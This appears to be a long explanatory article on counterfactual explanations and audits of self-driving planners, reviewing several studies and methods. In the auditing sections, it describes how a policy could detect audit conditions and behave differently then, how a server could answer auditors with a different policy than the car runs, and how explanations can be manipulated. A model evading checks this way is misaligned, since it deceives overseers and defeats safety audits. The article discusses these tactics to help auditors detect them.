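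Real recordings don't come with a list of a planner's mistakes, so Guo and colleagues generated 400 synthetic scenes and wrote a simple planner with two planted faults. The planner brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards when it is sunny. The average mailbox has an influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, which gives a score of 0.84 × 0.94 = 0.79, so the method flags it. The average car in or entering the lane has nearly as much influence, 0.76, but the method doesn't flag it because its plausibility is 0.78.

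They compared four rules for flagging objects. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were planted faults, recall is the share of planted faults that the rule flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies with conditions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
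| CADET score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Influence alone finds most of the faults but also flags the cars and pedestrians that the planner should brake for. Plausibility alone flags every roadside tree, including the many that do not affect the planner's braking. The figures average five random seeds, with standard deviations below 0.04. However, the synthetic planner brakes correctly for objects that are in its path or entering it, and the plausibility formula uses the same properties, so the result shows that CADET finds roadside shortcuts when its criteria for a proper cause match the planner's. With a planner that relied only weakly on the shortcuts, F1 fell to 0.61.

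Guo and colleagues tested SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. They removed each of 4,016 detected objects by zeroing the planner's internal record of it, and measured the relative change in the planned path. Removing an object with high plausibility changed the path by 0.046 on average, compared with 0.005 for an object with low plausibility, a ratio of 9.5 before rounding. Yet removing the most influential low-plausibility object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing the average high-plausibility object.

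That last comparison is between a maximum and an average. Each frame had about 50 objects, most of them implausible, and the largest of several dozen values will usually be well above their mean. Some irrelevant objects therefore have as much influence as a typical relevant one, but they may have less than the most important relevant object in the frame. The study measured single decisions, with the planner's memory of earlier frames cleared. It gives no uncertainty intervals for the real data, and they would probably be wide, because 81 frames at two frames per second cover only about 40 seconds of driving and a later breakdown counts only 64 relevant objects.

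### A stability score that could not fail

Guo and colleagues also tried to repair planners by deleting the flagged objects before the planner chose its path. They first measured success with a stability score, defined as 1 minus the average change in the path when the irrelevant objects are deleted from a scene. They noticed that this score was flawed if the plausibility formula also decided which objects counted as irrelevant. A repair that deletes every object with low plausibility leaves the test with nothing to delete, so the path can't change and the score is exactly 1.00 whether or not the repair removed a real fault. An auditor would make the same mistake by disabling the braking policy's lamp input and then testing the repair by zeroing the lamp.

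Two other tests replaced the flawed one. The first deletes objects that are irrelevant because of how the scene was built, and the second inserts a new irrelevant object and reruns the whole procedure.

| Repair | Flawed score | Known irrelevant objects | Inserted object | Objects deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 | 0% |
| Delete all implausible objects | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 67% |
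| Delete objects flagged by CADET | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 | 13% |

The cruder repair, deleting objects by influence alone, still scores higher on the better tests because it leaves the planner with almost no objects to react to. It also reached 0.97 on the insertion test, but the share of correct responses to a changed hazard fell from 0.69 to 0.17. Stability therefore has to be judged together with the number of deletions and the planner's response to real hazards.

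On SparseDrive, only the flawed score was available, and it rose from 0.887 to 0.896. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's grew from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues conclude that distance from the human path does not measure whether a planner relies on the right objects. The distance may also have grown slightly because some of the flagged objects carried useful information.

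### Where the physics rule fails

The plausibility formula applies only to objects that the detector found, and it multiplies its other terms by the detector's confidence. Suppose the detector finds a car directly ahead with a confidence of 0.3, and the car's class weight is 1. Its plausibility is then at most 0.3. If the planner relies on this car more than on any other object, the score is at least 0.7, so CADET flags the car and the repair deletes it.

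The formula also tests only whether the car might hit an object, not whether the object is informative. A row of stopped cars in the next lane can be a good reason to slow down, because someone may step out from between them. The rule never flags an object in the car's path, even if the planner reacts to it for a bad reason. It can't be applied to the brake lamp, which is a signal inside the car and has no position on the road. Guo and colleagues report that their method missed mailboxes close to the lane, flagged some slow, distant cars that were about to cut in, and would not catch a shortcut spread thinly over many objects.

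### Pedestrians inserted and removed

Researchers do not need a general rule about relevance if they test an object that plainly should matter. *RAP* (2025) introduced a planner that works from camera images and was trained partly on simplified 3D renderings. Carnegie Mellon's *Analysis* gives the results of a 2026 test of this planner, in which a project team used an image generator to add jaywalkers to 48 recorded scenes at three levels of crowding, producing 144 images. The team counted how often the planned path stopped before the pedestrian.

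At 3 metres per second, RAP planned a stop in 48.6% of the images, although the car could physically have stopped in all of them. At 7.5 metres per second, it planned a stop in 7.6%. The test used single plans without closed-loop driving, and the team reports no confidence intervals. The 144 images show 48 scenes three times each, so they are not independent. With a sample size of 48, the Wilson intervals are about 35% to 62% at the lower speed and 3% to 19% at the higher one, so chance is still unlikely to explain the drop.

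The planner also receives the car's current acceleration. When the team set this input to −2 metres per second squared, as if the car were already braking, the stopping rate at 3 metres per second rose from 48.6% to 96.5%. The team concluded that the model can stop but does not brake enough from the image alone, and that perception did not cause the failure.

As with the brake lamp, the planner may only be continuing the braking reported in its input. A car travelling at 3 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second stops in 1.5 seconds, after 2.25 metres, so a planner that merely continued that braking would stop in nearly every image, with or without a pedestrian. The stopping rate with the acceleration set to −2 and nobody in the road is needed to check this, but it is missing. If that rate were also about 96%, the result would show a copycat planner and would not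 measure its response to pedestrians. The 48.6% needs the same check, because the pedestrian's effect is that figure minus the rate at which RAP stops on an empty road.

The team attributes the failures to the training data, 103,173 scenes in which the hardest braking was 4.84 metres per second squared and there were no emergency stops. The lack of hard braking may explain the failures at high speed, but stopping from 3 metres per second within 5 metres takes only gentle braking, at 0.9 metres per second squared. Carnegie Mellon's *Problem Statement* gives a figure that fits the low-speed failures better, reporting that fewer than 0.01% of training samples contain jaywalkers or unguarded obstacles.

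Inserting stop signs, speed-limit signs or school-zone signs had almost no effect on RAP's planned path, no more than inserting a sign unrelated to traffic. RAP's internal image features did change when a sign appeared, so the team concluded that the planner detects signs but does not act on them. The changed features are weak evidence of recognition, because almost any new object in an image would alter them. The lack of response is better established, and the simplified renderings used in training contain no signs.

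Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made the paired comparison for six other planners by erasing real pedestrians from photographs. The car was stationary in many of the recordings, so they also ran each scene with the speed input set to 4 and 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where that person went. When the pedestrian was restored, the path moved clearly away in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). This rate may understate what the planners can do, because the images still came from a mostly stationary car, and training may seldom have included such images with a nonzero speed input.

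Their results also show why the size of an effect is not enough to judge a planner's response. At the recorded speeds, the pedestrian's presence shifted the planned path substantially in 121 cases, away from the pedestrian in 43 and towards the pedestrian in 42. Making the image look like night, which should not change the correct path, shifted every planner's path more than removing the pedestrian did. Yang and colleagues measured single plans. They give 95% intervals for each planner's main measures, but not for the 1.9% figure.

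### Which object mattered most?

Counterfactual Vision Action Analysis (CVAA) ranks all the objects in a scene by their influence on the planned path. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) took 210 nuScenes images, painted out one object at a time, and ran Alpamayo 1, a model that generates both text and a planned path. They averaged several sampled paths for each image and measured how far the average moved when an object was removed. Removing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, and removing a green one moved it by 0.23 metres. Other results were harder to justify. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one who was stepping into the car's way.

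The rankings were unstable. Across three runs with different random seeds, only 39.7% of the objects in the top three stayed there. Panda and colleagues take this as a sign that the model combines cues from many objects. A pedestrian on a crossing and two red lights are each a reason to stop, so removing any one of them may change little. Removing single objects can't solve this substitute problem. But random sampling could also change the rankings. Panda and colleagues report no comparison of two runs on the same unedited image, which would show how much the path varies by chance. Some of the ranking is probably real, since a scene has about 15 objects and chance alone would keep a top-three object in the top three only about 20% of the time.

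Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's in 49.3% of cases. The study presents this as evidence that the model does not simply follow the most safety-critical object, but random shifts of the path would also produce a figure close to one half. The study measured single plans and gives no uncertainty intervals for the effects. It also blanked every camera except the front one, which may have made the model behave unusually.

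A noise threshold addresses some of these doubts. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed objects from more than 80,000 simulated scenes for PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects. They found that reordering the list changed the plan, although order should not matter. They therefore counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres, the levels that reordering exceeded only 1% of the time. The drawback is that an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second counts as irrelevant.

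They used the results to test attention weights, internal numbers that engineers often display as a map of which inputs a model uses. On straight single-lane roads, a lenient threshold on these weights selected 98.3% of the relevant objects. Even with a strict threshold, only about a quarter of the selected objects were relevant. In scenes with two relevant objects, fewer than half of the relevant objects were selected. These results also came from single plans, without intervals. An attention map is therefore a poor substitute for removing the object and running the planner again.

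### Causes that sustain and causes that trigger

All these removals are made at a single moment, which can miss the reason a manoeuvre began. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the objects in a scene by whether removing them would have changed the car's behaviour. An active object would have made a difference if it had been absent for the past two seconds. A dormant object does not affect the car yet but could within half a second, like a pedestrian about to step off the kerb. A distractor is visible but has no realistic way to affect the car.

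Active causes are either sustaining or triggering. A sustaining cause, such as a car ahead that the driver is following, is one whose removal now would change what the car does. A triggering cause has already had its effect, like a green light that the car has just passed. Removing the light now would not affect the car, but without it the car would not have entered the junction.

The two-step braking example shows how a single-frame test can point to the wrong cause. Suppose the pedestrian score is 0.9 at step 1 and the detector then loses the pedestrian, so the score is 0 at step 2. Zeroing the score at step 2 has no effect because it is already 0. If the lamp is lit, zeroing it lowers the probability of braking at step 2 from 0.269 to 0.047, so the lamp looks like the only cause. But zeroing the score at step 1 lowers the overall probability of braking at step 2 from 0.190 to 0.058, because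 the pedestrian triggered the braking and the lamp sustained it. An engineer looking for triggers has to zero the input over a longer stretch of the drive.

The benchmark applies these categories to nuScenes scenes, with 7,285 questions and 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. The categories rest on judgement because nobody could rerun the recorded drives with an object removed. A language model proposed them and people reviewed every scene, correcting 46% of the proposals. A later check of 365 questions found an error rate of 0.82%, with a 95% interval of 0.28% to 2.39%. The labels describe what influenced the recorded driver, so a correct answer shows that a model can identify the driver's reasons, but the model's own path may depend on something else.

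The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 45.8%, and four models did worse than guessing. Chembu and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between the models' accuracy and the error of their planned paths in ordinary scenes, and concluded that language and planning are decoupled. They give no interval for this correlation, but a standard calculation for 13 models gives roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with a substantial positive or negative correlation. The benchmark scores answers and short paths for individual scenes, not whole drives.

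Tests within a single model are more direct. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased the object a model had given as its reason for a manoeuvre. The model's new text never cited the missing object, but its new path did not always follow the manoeuvre the text described. Even in unedited scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 planned a path to the side it had announced in only 71 of 155 cases, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. Manalu and colleagues used three random seeds and single plans, and report no intervals. A simple 95% interval for Alpamayo 1.5 runs from about 38% to 54%, so these results do not show that its announcements of "left" or "right" predicted its path better than a coin toss.

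## What people conclude from these explanations

An engineer who reports a fall from 0.931 to 0.269 wants readers to learn how the policy will behave or what is wrong with it. Researchers test the first by asking people to predict a model's decisions on new cases, and the second by planting a fault in the model and counting how many people find it. Many studies instead ask only whether people like the explanation or trust the car more after reading it.

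Someone can predict a policy well and still miss its fault. Suppose a reader believes that a braking policy follows the pedestrian detector, when it has the exchanged weights, 2s + 4L, and relies mostly on the lamp. The detector's score and the lamp agree in 88 of the 100 frames of the small training log, so in those frames the reader correctly predicts whether the car is more likely than not to brake. The reader is wrong only in the other 12, where the policy follows the lamp.

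### Prediction and fault-finding

*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured both abilities with an image classifier that decides whether a car can turn right. OCTET searches for a small change to a street scene that reverses the decision, such as moving another car or brightening its brake lights, so it produces nearest counterfactuals rather than runs with one input set to zero. The classifier had a planted fault that made cars on the left of the road also affect its decision about turning right.

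The participants were 40 volunteers familiar with deep learning, in two groups of 20. Everyone saw 16 images with the classifier's decisions, and one group also saw a counterfactual for each image. Both groups then predicted the decisions on 12 new images without any explanations.

| | With counterfactuals | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 70% | 52.5% |
| Found the planted fault | 65% | 0% |

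The difference in prediction is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028), but it is only about two more correct answers out of 12. Zemni and colleagues chose the images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A participant who ignored the classifier and judged the road perfectly would therefore have scored 50%, and the control group scored barely higher.

More strikingly, 13 of 20 people found the planted fault (Wilson interval 43% to 82%), compared with an interval of 0% to 16% for the control group. However, the scoring was crude, since it counted anyone who used the word "left" in their written answers. The form also included a direct question about whether participants had noticed a problem, and some in the control group blamed yellow lines or the car in front. Everyone saw the faulty classifier, so the study can't show how often counterfactuals would lead people to report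 a fault in a sound one.

The counterfactuals may also have helped simply by providing more examples. Each one added an image that the classifier gave the opposite decision, so one group learned from 32 cases and the other from 16. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used a stronger comparison in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They asked 240 people which attributes of synthetic images mattered to a model, and compared explanations with a baseline that showed people various inputs and the model's predictions. Counterfactuals did about as well as this baseline overall, although they helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

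GIFT, a later method described in Zablocki's *Explaining vision-based driving models* (2025), turns many counterfactuals into a general statement. One model captions what changed in each counterfactual, and another proposes rules from the captions. GIFT then tests each rule by editing images, for example by adding or removing traffic in the left lane, and measures how often the decision changes. Zablocki's slides repeat the 2023 results and add a detection rate of 100% with GIFT, but they give no sample size or study design for that figure.

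The evidence for whole runs is weaker. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, showed online workers videos of an agent moving through a grid of four rooms. The agent had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from the room used in the test. One group watched ordinary runs, and another watched runs containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action. The third group watched "counterfactual" runs, in which a separate program first steered the agent to a randomly chosen place.

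Participants then tried to pick the agent's real behaviour from three videos. They were right 36.4% of the time with counterfactual runs, compared with 4% for ordinary runs and 14.6% for the moments of certainty. The difference was statistically significant with only ten people per group, but guessing would have given 33.3%, so counterfactual runs mainly kept people from being misled. The other groups had never seen the agent start from the test room, and Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed. They were right 69% of the time with counterfactual runs and 63% to 64% without, which was not a significant difference.

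A braking report could mislead readers in the same way if all its factual runs came from scenes the policy handles well. But these early studies used a yes-or-no classifier and a grid of rooms, so their percentages are a poor guide to how well people would understand a current driving planner.

### Satisfaction, trust and anxiety

People who rate explanations of driving tend to prefer those that give the car's purpose. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025), 54 people watched short animations of traffic and explained a car's behaviour by giving its purpose, what had influenced it (a mechanistic explanation), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (a counterfactual explanation). Another 382 people rated these explanations on five-point scales. The explanations form a dataset called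 HEADD.

Raters scored purpose and mechanistic explanations higher than counterfactual ones for quality, which combined how satisfying, complete and detailed they seemed. The differences were small, with regression coefficients of 0.09 for purpose (95% interval 0.05 to 0.13) and 0.10 for mechanism (0.05 to 0.14). For trust, the advantage of purpose was 0.04, with an interval that included zero. The comparison also put counterfactuals at a disadvantage because their writers had to change the scene, while raters judged how well each text explained what the car actually did.

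Gyevnar and colleagues also describe earlier experiments with the opposite result. In one, Celar and Byrne showed people an algorithm's decisions about whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. People were more satisfied with counterfactuals such as "if the person had drunk 3 units" than with statements of what caused the decision. In this line of research, counterfactuals also helped people predict an algorithm's decisions. Counterfactuals may work better for a simple rule about units of alcohol than for traffic. The HEADD study did not test prediction, and its participants never saw a policy's inputs or outputs, so a high rating is not evidence that an explanation was accurate.

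*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a program that rewinds a drive to before a manoeuvre, simulates 100 alternative continuations, and identifies what tended to accompany the manoeuvre and what the car gained by it. Although CEMA computes its explanations from simulations, it can phrase them as a plain purpose, such as reaching the destination sooner. In a study with 200 participants, its explanations scored at least as well as the best-rated ones written by people, and participants trusted autonomous vehicles slightly more after reading them. Nobody tested whether participants could predict the car's behaviour any better, so the extra trust may not have been justified.

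More detail can also make people uneasy. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) took 39 people on three drives in a virtual-reality simulator, each about four minutes long and with spoken explanations. In one drive, the explanations were vague enough to hide every detection error, for example by calling a cyclist a "vehicle". In the other two, they were specific and exposed errors, in 1 of 22 explanations in one drive and 12 of 24 in the other. The errors never affected the driving. The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales.

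| Explanations | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Wanted to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 5% errors | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% errors | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

Anxiety rose when the explanations repeatedly revealed mistakes, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist. Specific wording alone did not raise it, since the first two rows are nearly identical in the anxiety column. Vague wording did not make passengers feel significantly safer than either kind of specific wording. Omeiza and colleagues conclude that explanations should suit their audience, and note that specific details could help developers improve the car's perception.

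### CW-Net and the unexpected stops

Concept-based explanations did worse than the simple baseline in the study by Sixt and colleagues, but a newer concept-based method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), has corrected mistaken beliefs about a real car. MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, developed CW-Net. The engineers insert a module into the middle of a learned planner, according to MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The module converts the planner's internal signals into concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the last part of the planner must use these concepts to choose a path. A display shows the active concepts while the car drives.

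*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test in which the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed that the cone was the reason, but when the researchers removed it, the car still stopped. Removing the cone was a physical version of a zeroed run, and it ruled out the driver's theory without suggesting another. The concept display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, but it did not identify which input had activated that concept. Zeroing the planner's inputs one at a time could help to find it.

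In another test, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The driver concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist, until the display showed that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision and a separate emergency system had stopped the car. The driver then became more cautious around cyclists. Removing the cyclist would not have revealed this fault, because the car would not have needed to stop and the planner would have appeared to be working. To find the fault, an engineer would have had to switch off the emergency system or examine the planner's path directly.

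*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) appeared as a preprint before *Nature* published the work in 2026. MIT reports that in online studies using driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict the car's behaviour, not only to reject one wrong theory about it.

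CW-Net explains a planner that contains the added module. According to Tomov, adding the module changed driving performance by less than 1% in benchmark tests. But two planners can drive equally well while relying on different inputs, so an auditor would still need to know whether the car on the road uses the version with the module.

### What carries over to auditors

None of these studies was designed to test auditors, who know the field, can spend weeks on a case, and look for faults that a manufacturer may prefer not to find. Nor did any of them show people the usual result of setting an input to zero, which is a change in probability reported with its baseline value and an interval.

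Ratings of satisfaction and trust carry over least to auditing. An auditor doesn't need to enjoy an explanation, and should see the detection errors that made passengers anxious. The planted-fault result is more relevant because the participants knew about deep learning, but 7 of the 20 who saw counterfactuals still missed the fault after being asked directly about problems. More time might have helped them, and Frost and colleagues suggest testing developers who can study an agent at length.

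People with technical knowledge can still misread these explanations. *GLOBE-CE* (2023) describes a study in which 24 people with backgrounds in AI looked for bias in rules describing what rejected applicants would have to change to be accepted. Seven failed a question that checked whether they understood the concepts. One model was biased against women in its decisions but against men in the changes it required. Participants could identify this only if they knew what proportion of people each rule applied to. For a braking policy, the equivalent information is how many frames show an effect like the one reported.

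The CW-Net road tests come closest to an audit, because the people involved could form a theory and then change the road to test it. An auditor who can request new runs with an input set to zero can also test theories, but one who receives only the manufacturer's chosen examples cannot, and may also be given explanations designed to mislead.

A direct test could use the two small braking policies. Each auditor would receive logs from either the original or the exchanged version, with or without zeroed runs. The auditor would predict how often the car brakes when the score is 0.9 and the lamp is off (0.646 for the original and 0.231 for the exchanged version) and say whether the policy relies too heavily on the lamp. Including the original policy would make it possible to measure false alarms, which the OCTET study could not do. The test would need about 36 auditors in each group to have an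 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct verdicts from 50% to 80%.

### Wording the braking result

Here is a misleading report of the logged frame:

> The car braked because it detected a pedestrian.

This is a better one:

In this frame, the brake lamp is lit, the speed is 10 metres per second and the gap is 20 metres. With these unchanged, lowering the detector's raw score from 0.9 to 0, its reading when it finds nobody, reduces the policy's probability of braking from 0.931 to 0.269. With the score set to 0.15, its training average, the probability is 0.401. Given that the car braked, the probability that it would not have braked with a score of 0 is between 0.711 and 0.785.

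The short version leaves out the units and the baseline value. "Detected" turns a score between 0 and 1 into a yes or no, and without the baseline a reader can't tell whether the score accounts for a fall of 66 points or 53. "Because" suggests that the car would certainly not have braked otherwise, but the probability of that is at most 0.785. The short version also doesn't mention the lamp, which made braking more likely too.

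"Because" has several everyday meanings, and Gyevnar and colleagues found that people readily read purposes into driving. Even when asked only to describe what the car did, 38% of their participants' answers contained phrases such as "in order to" or "wait to". The short sentence could therefore mean any of the following:

| Possible meaning | What the calculations show |
|---|---|
| The detector score made braking more likely | 0.931 with the score, 0.269 with a raw score of 0 |
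| This car would not have braked without the score | Probability between 0.711 and 0.785 |
| The pedestrian's presence made braking more likely | 0.018 with the pedestrian removed and the lamp still lit |
| The car braked in order to protect the pedestrian | Nothing, since the formula contains no purposes |

The report should also specify which system it describes. For example, "The car stopped because of the cyclist" was true of Motional's car as a whole but false of its planner.

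A claim about collisions also needs a confidence interval. "A failed detector causes crashes" doesn't show how precise the estimate is. The engineer could instead write, "In 200 simulated scenes from 20 drives, holding the raw score at 0 raised the collision rate from 5% to 13%, an increase of 8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 15.6)."

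## What an auditor must be able to check

An auditor usually gets a claim such as "the probability of braking falls from 0.931 to 0.269" from the company that built the policy. The evidence for it is a counterfactual trace, the stored step-by-step record of a factual run and its zeroed run. The company decided which runs to make and which to submit, and it wants the policy to pass. The auditor therefore has to check that the trace comes from the policy in the car, that other runs would give similar results, and that the trace supports the claim.

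### Why traces make good evidence

By providing a trace, the company commits to numbers that someone else can try to reproduce. An auditor who runs the policy on the logged speed, gap and lamp with the score set to 0 should get 0.269, and any other result refutes the report. An auditor can't test a claim such as "the system prioritises pedestrians" this way, because it gives no inputs to run and no output to compare.

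To run the check, the auditor only needs to be able to set the policy's inputs and read its output. The company can hand over the policy as a sealed program and keep its weights (the learned numbers inside a neural network) as a trade secret. The same check works on a four-term formula, a large network and later versions of either.

Paired runs can also reveal behaviour that is missing from the log. *CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) audits systems that query a cheap language model first and an expensive one only if the first answer looks doubtful. Such a system would seem better than it is if it read the correct answer before deciding whether to query the expensive model. The audit replays each decision with the same random draws and the same permitted information, and changes only information the system should not have access to yet. If the decision changes, the system used that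 information, whether or not the log records it. In tests with planted faults, the audit caught 99.8% of the unlogged reads and raised no false alarms on clean runs.

The same test works for a braking policy. If the company states that the policy has four inputs, the auditor can fix all four and the random draw, then change the car's location, the time of day or a flag that marks the car as under test. If the braking decision changes, the policy has an input that the company did not state.

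Hu and colleagues also prove a limit on audits that rely on summaries. If a valid and an invalid trace have the same summary, an auditor who sees only the summary has to give both the same verdict. For example, an auditor can't tell from a 13% collision rate in the zeroed runs whether the engineer zeroed the score before or after other software had read it, so the auditor needs to see the steps in the trace.

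Their audit tests only the hidden information that the auditor thought to change, and it relies on the recorder being honest.

### A policy built to pass

A developer can design a model to mislead an audit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* for nearest counterfactuals, which identify the smallest change that would reverse an applicant's rejection. Their models appeared to require equally difficult changes from every group. But after a small, specific alteration to an applicant's data, the search for a counterfactual found a much easier change, up to 20 times easier for some groups. The attack exploits this search, which isn't part of a run with one input set to zero.

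Zeroed runs are also open to an attack that Slack and colleagues demonstrated in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. Many explanation methods feed a model artificial inputs, and a model that detects these inputs can behave well on them while discriminating on real cases.

The braking policy with the exchanged weights, 2s + 4L, relies mostly on the lamp. In the logged frame it brakes with probability 0.943, and zeroing the lamp lowers this to 0.231. Its developer could add a rule that returns a braking probability of 0.90 whenever the lamp is off and the car is slowing down hard. On the road, a car that is slowing down hard nearly always has its lamp lit, so the rule would hardly ever apply and the car would drive as before. In the audit, the rule would apply whenever the recorded car was slowing down hard, because zeroing the lamp leaves the recorded deceleration in place. The lamp's measured effect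 would drop from 0.711 to 0.043.

An auditor can catch this by looking for real frames with the lamp off and a score of 0.9, where the policy returns 0.231. Zeroing the lamp and the deceleration together, or disconnecting the lamp for a whole drive, would also expose the rule. The auditor should keep these tests secret, so that the developer would have to guess them in advance to write further rules against them. Volkswagen has used a similar rule, in diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

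The same result can arise without cheating if training never covered such frames.

### When the company chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that requiring companies to explain themselves mostly gives them a chance to pick a convenient explanation, which they can do without lying. Every explanation method involves choices, and the company makes them despite its interest in the result. Often no fact about the model determines which choice is right. Bordt and colleagues add that an auditor with enough access to check the explanation could test the model directly and would not need the explanation.

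The company can choose a replacement method and a frame that give a convenient result for the braking policy. The score's decision effect in the logged frame ranges from −0.234 to −0.913, depending on what replaces the score. The choice of frame matters just as much. The lamp's effect is 28.5 points in the logged frame, but only about 5 points with a score of 1, a speed of 20 and a gap of 5, where the policy would brake almost regardless of the lamp. With four inputs, six replacement methods and 100 frames, the company has 2,400 correct numbers to choose from.

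A company can also choose which random draws to report. In the two-step example, zeroing the score at step 1 changes the action at that step but not at step 2 in about 43% of pairs. A company that wanted a drive in which the car "braked anyway" could expect to find one in two or three attempts.

Research on other kinds of explanation suggests that such choices often determine the answer. Mahale cites a companion study of claims about which internal parts of a network produced its output. The claim flipped in 73.2% of the pairs of defensible analyses that the study compared. Mahale also compared two rules for naming the responsible step in the four-step chain with one decisive step. The first picks the latest step with a clear effect on the outcome, and the second picks the step with the largest effect under shared draws. They disagreed in 52 of 60 runs. Mahale considers both answers defensible,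 because the first rule identifies where the outcome became inevitable and the second identifies whose action made the difference.

The objection is much weaker when the auditor makes the choices. A zeroed run that the auditor orders is a direct test of the model, which is what Bordt and colleagues would prefer. The order of events then matters:

1. The company files a hash of the policy and of the complete driving log. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
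2. The auditor names the frames, inputs, replacement values and random seeds.
3. The company or a third party runs them all and returns every result.

Random selection makes it hard to hide bad frames. Suppose the lamp has an unacceptably large effect in 5% of frames. A company that picks the frames can avoid them all. If the auditor draws 59 frames at random, the chance of getting at least one bad frame is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. The frames should come from different drives.

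### The auditor at the end of a cable

Many auditors can only send inputs to a system over a network and receive its answers. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare a service that lies about its reasons to a nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away with a false excuse. They show that someone who sees one decision and one explanation can't detect the lie, because the service can always construct a harmless model that gives the same decision. Contradictions between several explanations could expose the lie, but they found that an auditor is unlikely to spot one in practical settings.

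A carmaker could deceive an auditor even better than the bouncer could. Its cars could run the exchanged policy while its server answers the auditor with the original one. The answers would never contradict one another, because the original is a coherent policy. Requesting more zeroed runs from the server would not reveal the switch, since every result would be a genuine output of the original policy.

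The auditor can address this by comparing the company's answers with how a car behaves. At the logged speed and gap, the original policy brakes for a newly detected pedestrian with probability 0.646 and the exchanged one with probability 0.231. Suppose the auditor stages ten such encounters on a test track and rejects the answers if the car brakes in three or fewer. The auditor would then reject them about 3% of the time if the car ran the original policy and about 82% of the time if it ran the exchanged one. A cheaper check is to take the software from a car that the auditor picks and compare its hash with the one on file.

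### What the record has to contain

All these checks depend on what the company stored. Mahale's specification for systems that reach a decision in several steps lists twelve requirements, R1 to R12, and sorts them into three levels that go beyond the documents companies file today. At level 1, an auditor can reconstruct what happened and in what order. At level 2, the auditor can change one step of a drive and replay it with the original randomness. At level 3, the record holds up under a hostile reader's scrutiny. Each level includes the ones below it. The table restates the requirements for a braking policy.

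| Level | Requirement | For the braking policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1: identity and order | Drive number, step number, and the earlier step that set the lamp |
| 1 | R2: type of step | Detection, braking decision or command to the brakes |
| 1 | R3: content | Inputs and outputs of every step, or a hash of them with the data available elsewhere |
| 1 | R4: outcome rule | A fixed, versioned definition of "collision" that involves no learned model |
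| 2 | R5: keyed randomness | A key for every random draw, which depends only on the drive, the step and the repeat number |
| 2 | R6: probabilities | The probability of braking at every step |
| 2 | R7: software and hardware | Versions of the policy, the simulator and the processor |
| 2 | R8: side effects | A list of commands that a replay may repeat, such as simulated braking, and may not, such as real braking |
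| 2 | R9: surroundings | What the sensors picked up, and when |
| 3 | R10: retention | The same storage period for drive records as for technical documents |
| 3 | R11: completeness | One drive number across carmaker, detector supplier and fleet operator, and a list of who holds which part |
| 3 | R12: signs and exclusions | Direct and mediated effects with their signs, and the number of runs that any ratio leaves out |

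According to Mahale, most monitoring software already reaches level 1, but answering questions about causes requires level 2. R5 is the requirement to adopt first, and Mahale calls it "free at design time and impossible to add afterwards". If the log records only that the car braked, nobody can later recover the random number behind that decision, so the counterfactual for that decision can only be estimated as a range.

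A saved list of the random draws may be incomplete, because the zeroed run may use a number that the factual run never drew. With R5, anyone can compute that number from its key. If the auditor assigns the drive number, keys also make it harder to rerun a drive until a convenient result appears. A policy that always takes the same action for the same inputs makes no random draws, but its simulator still does.

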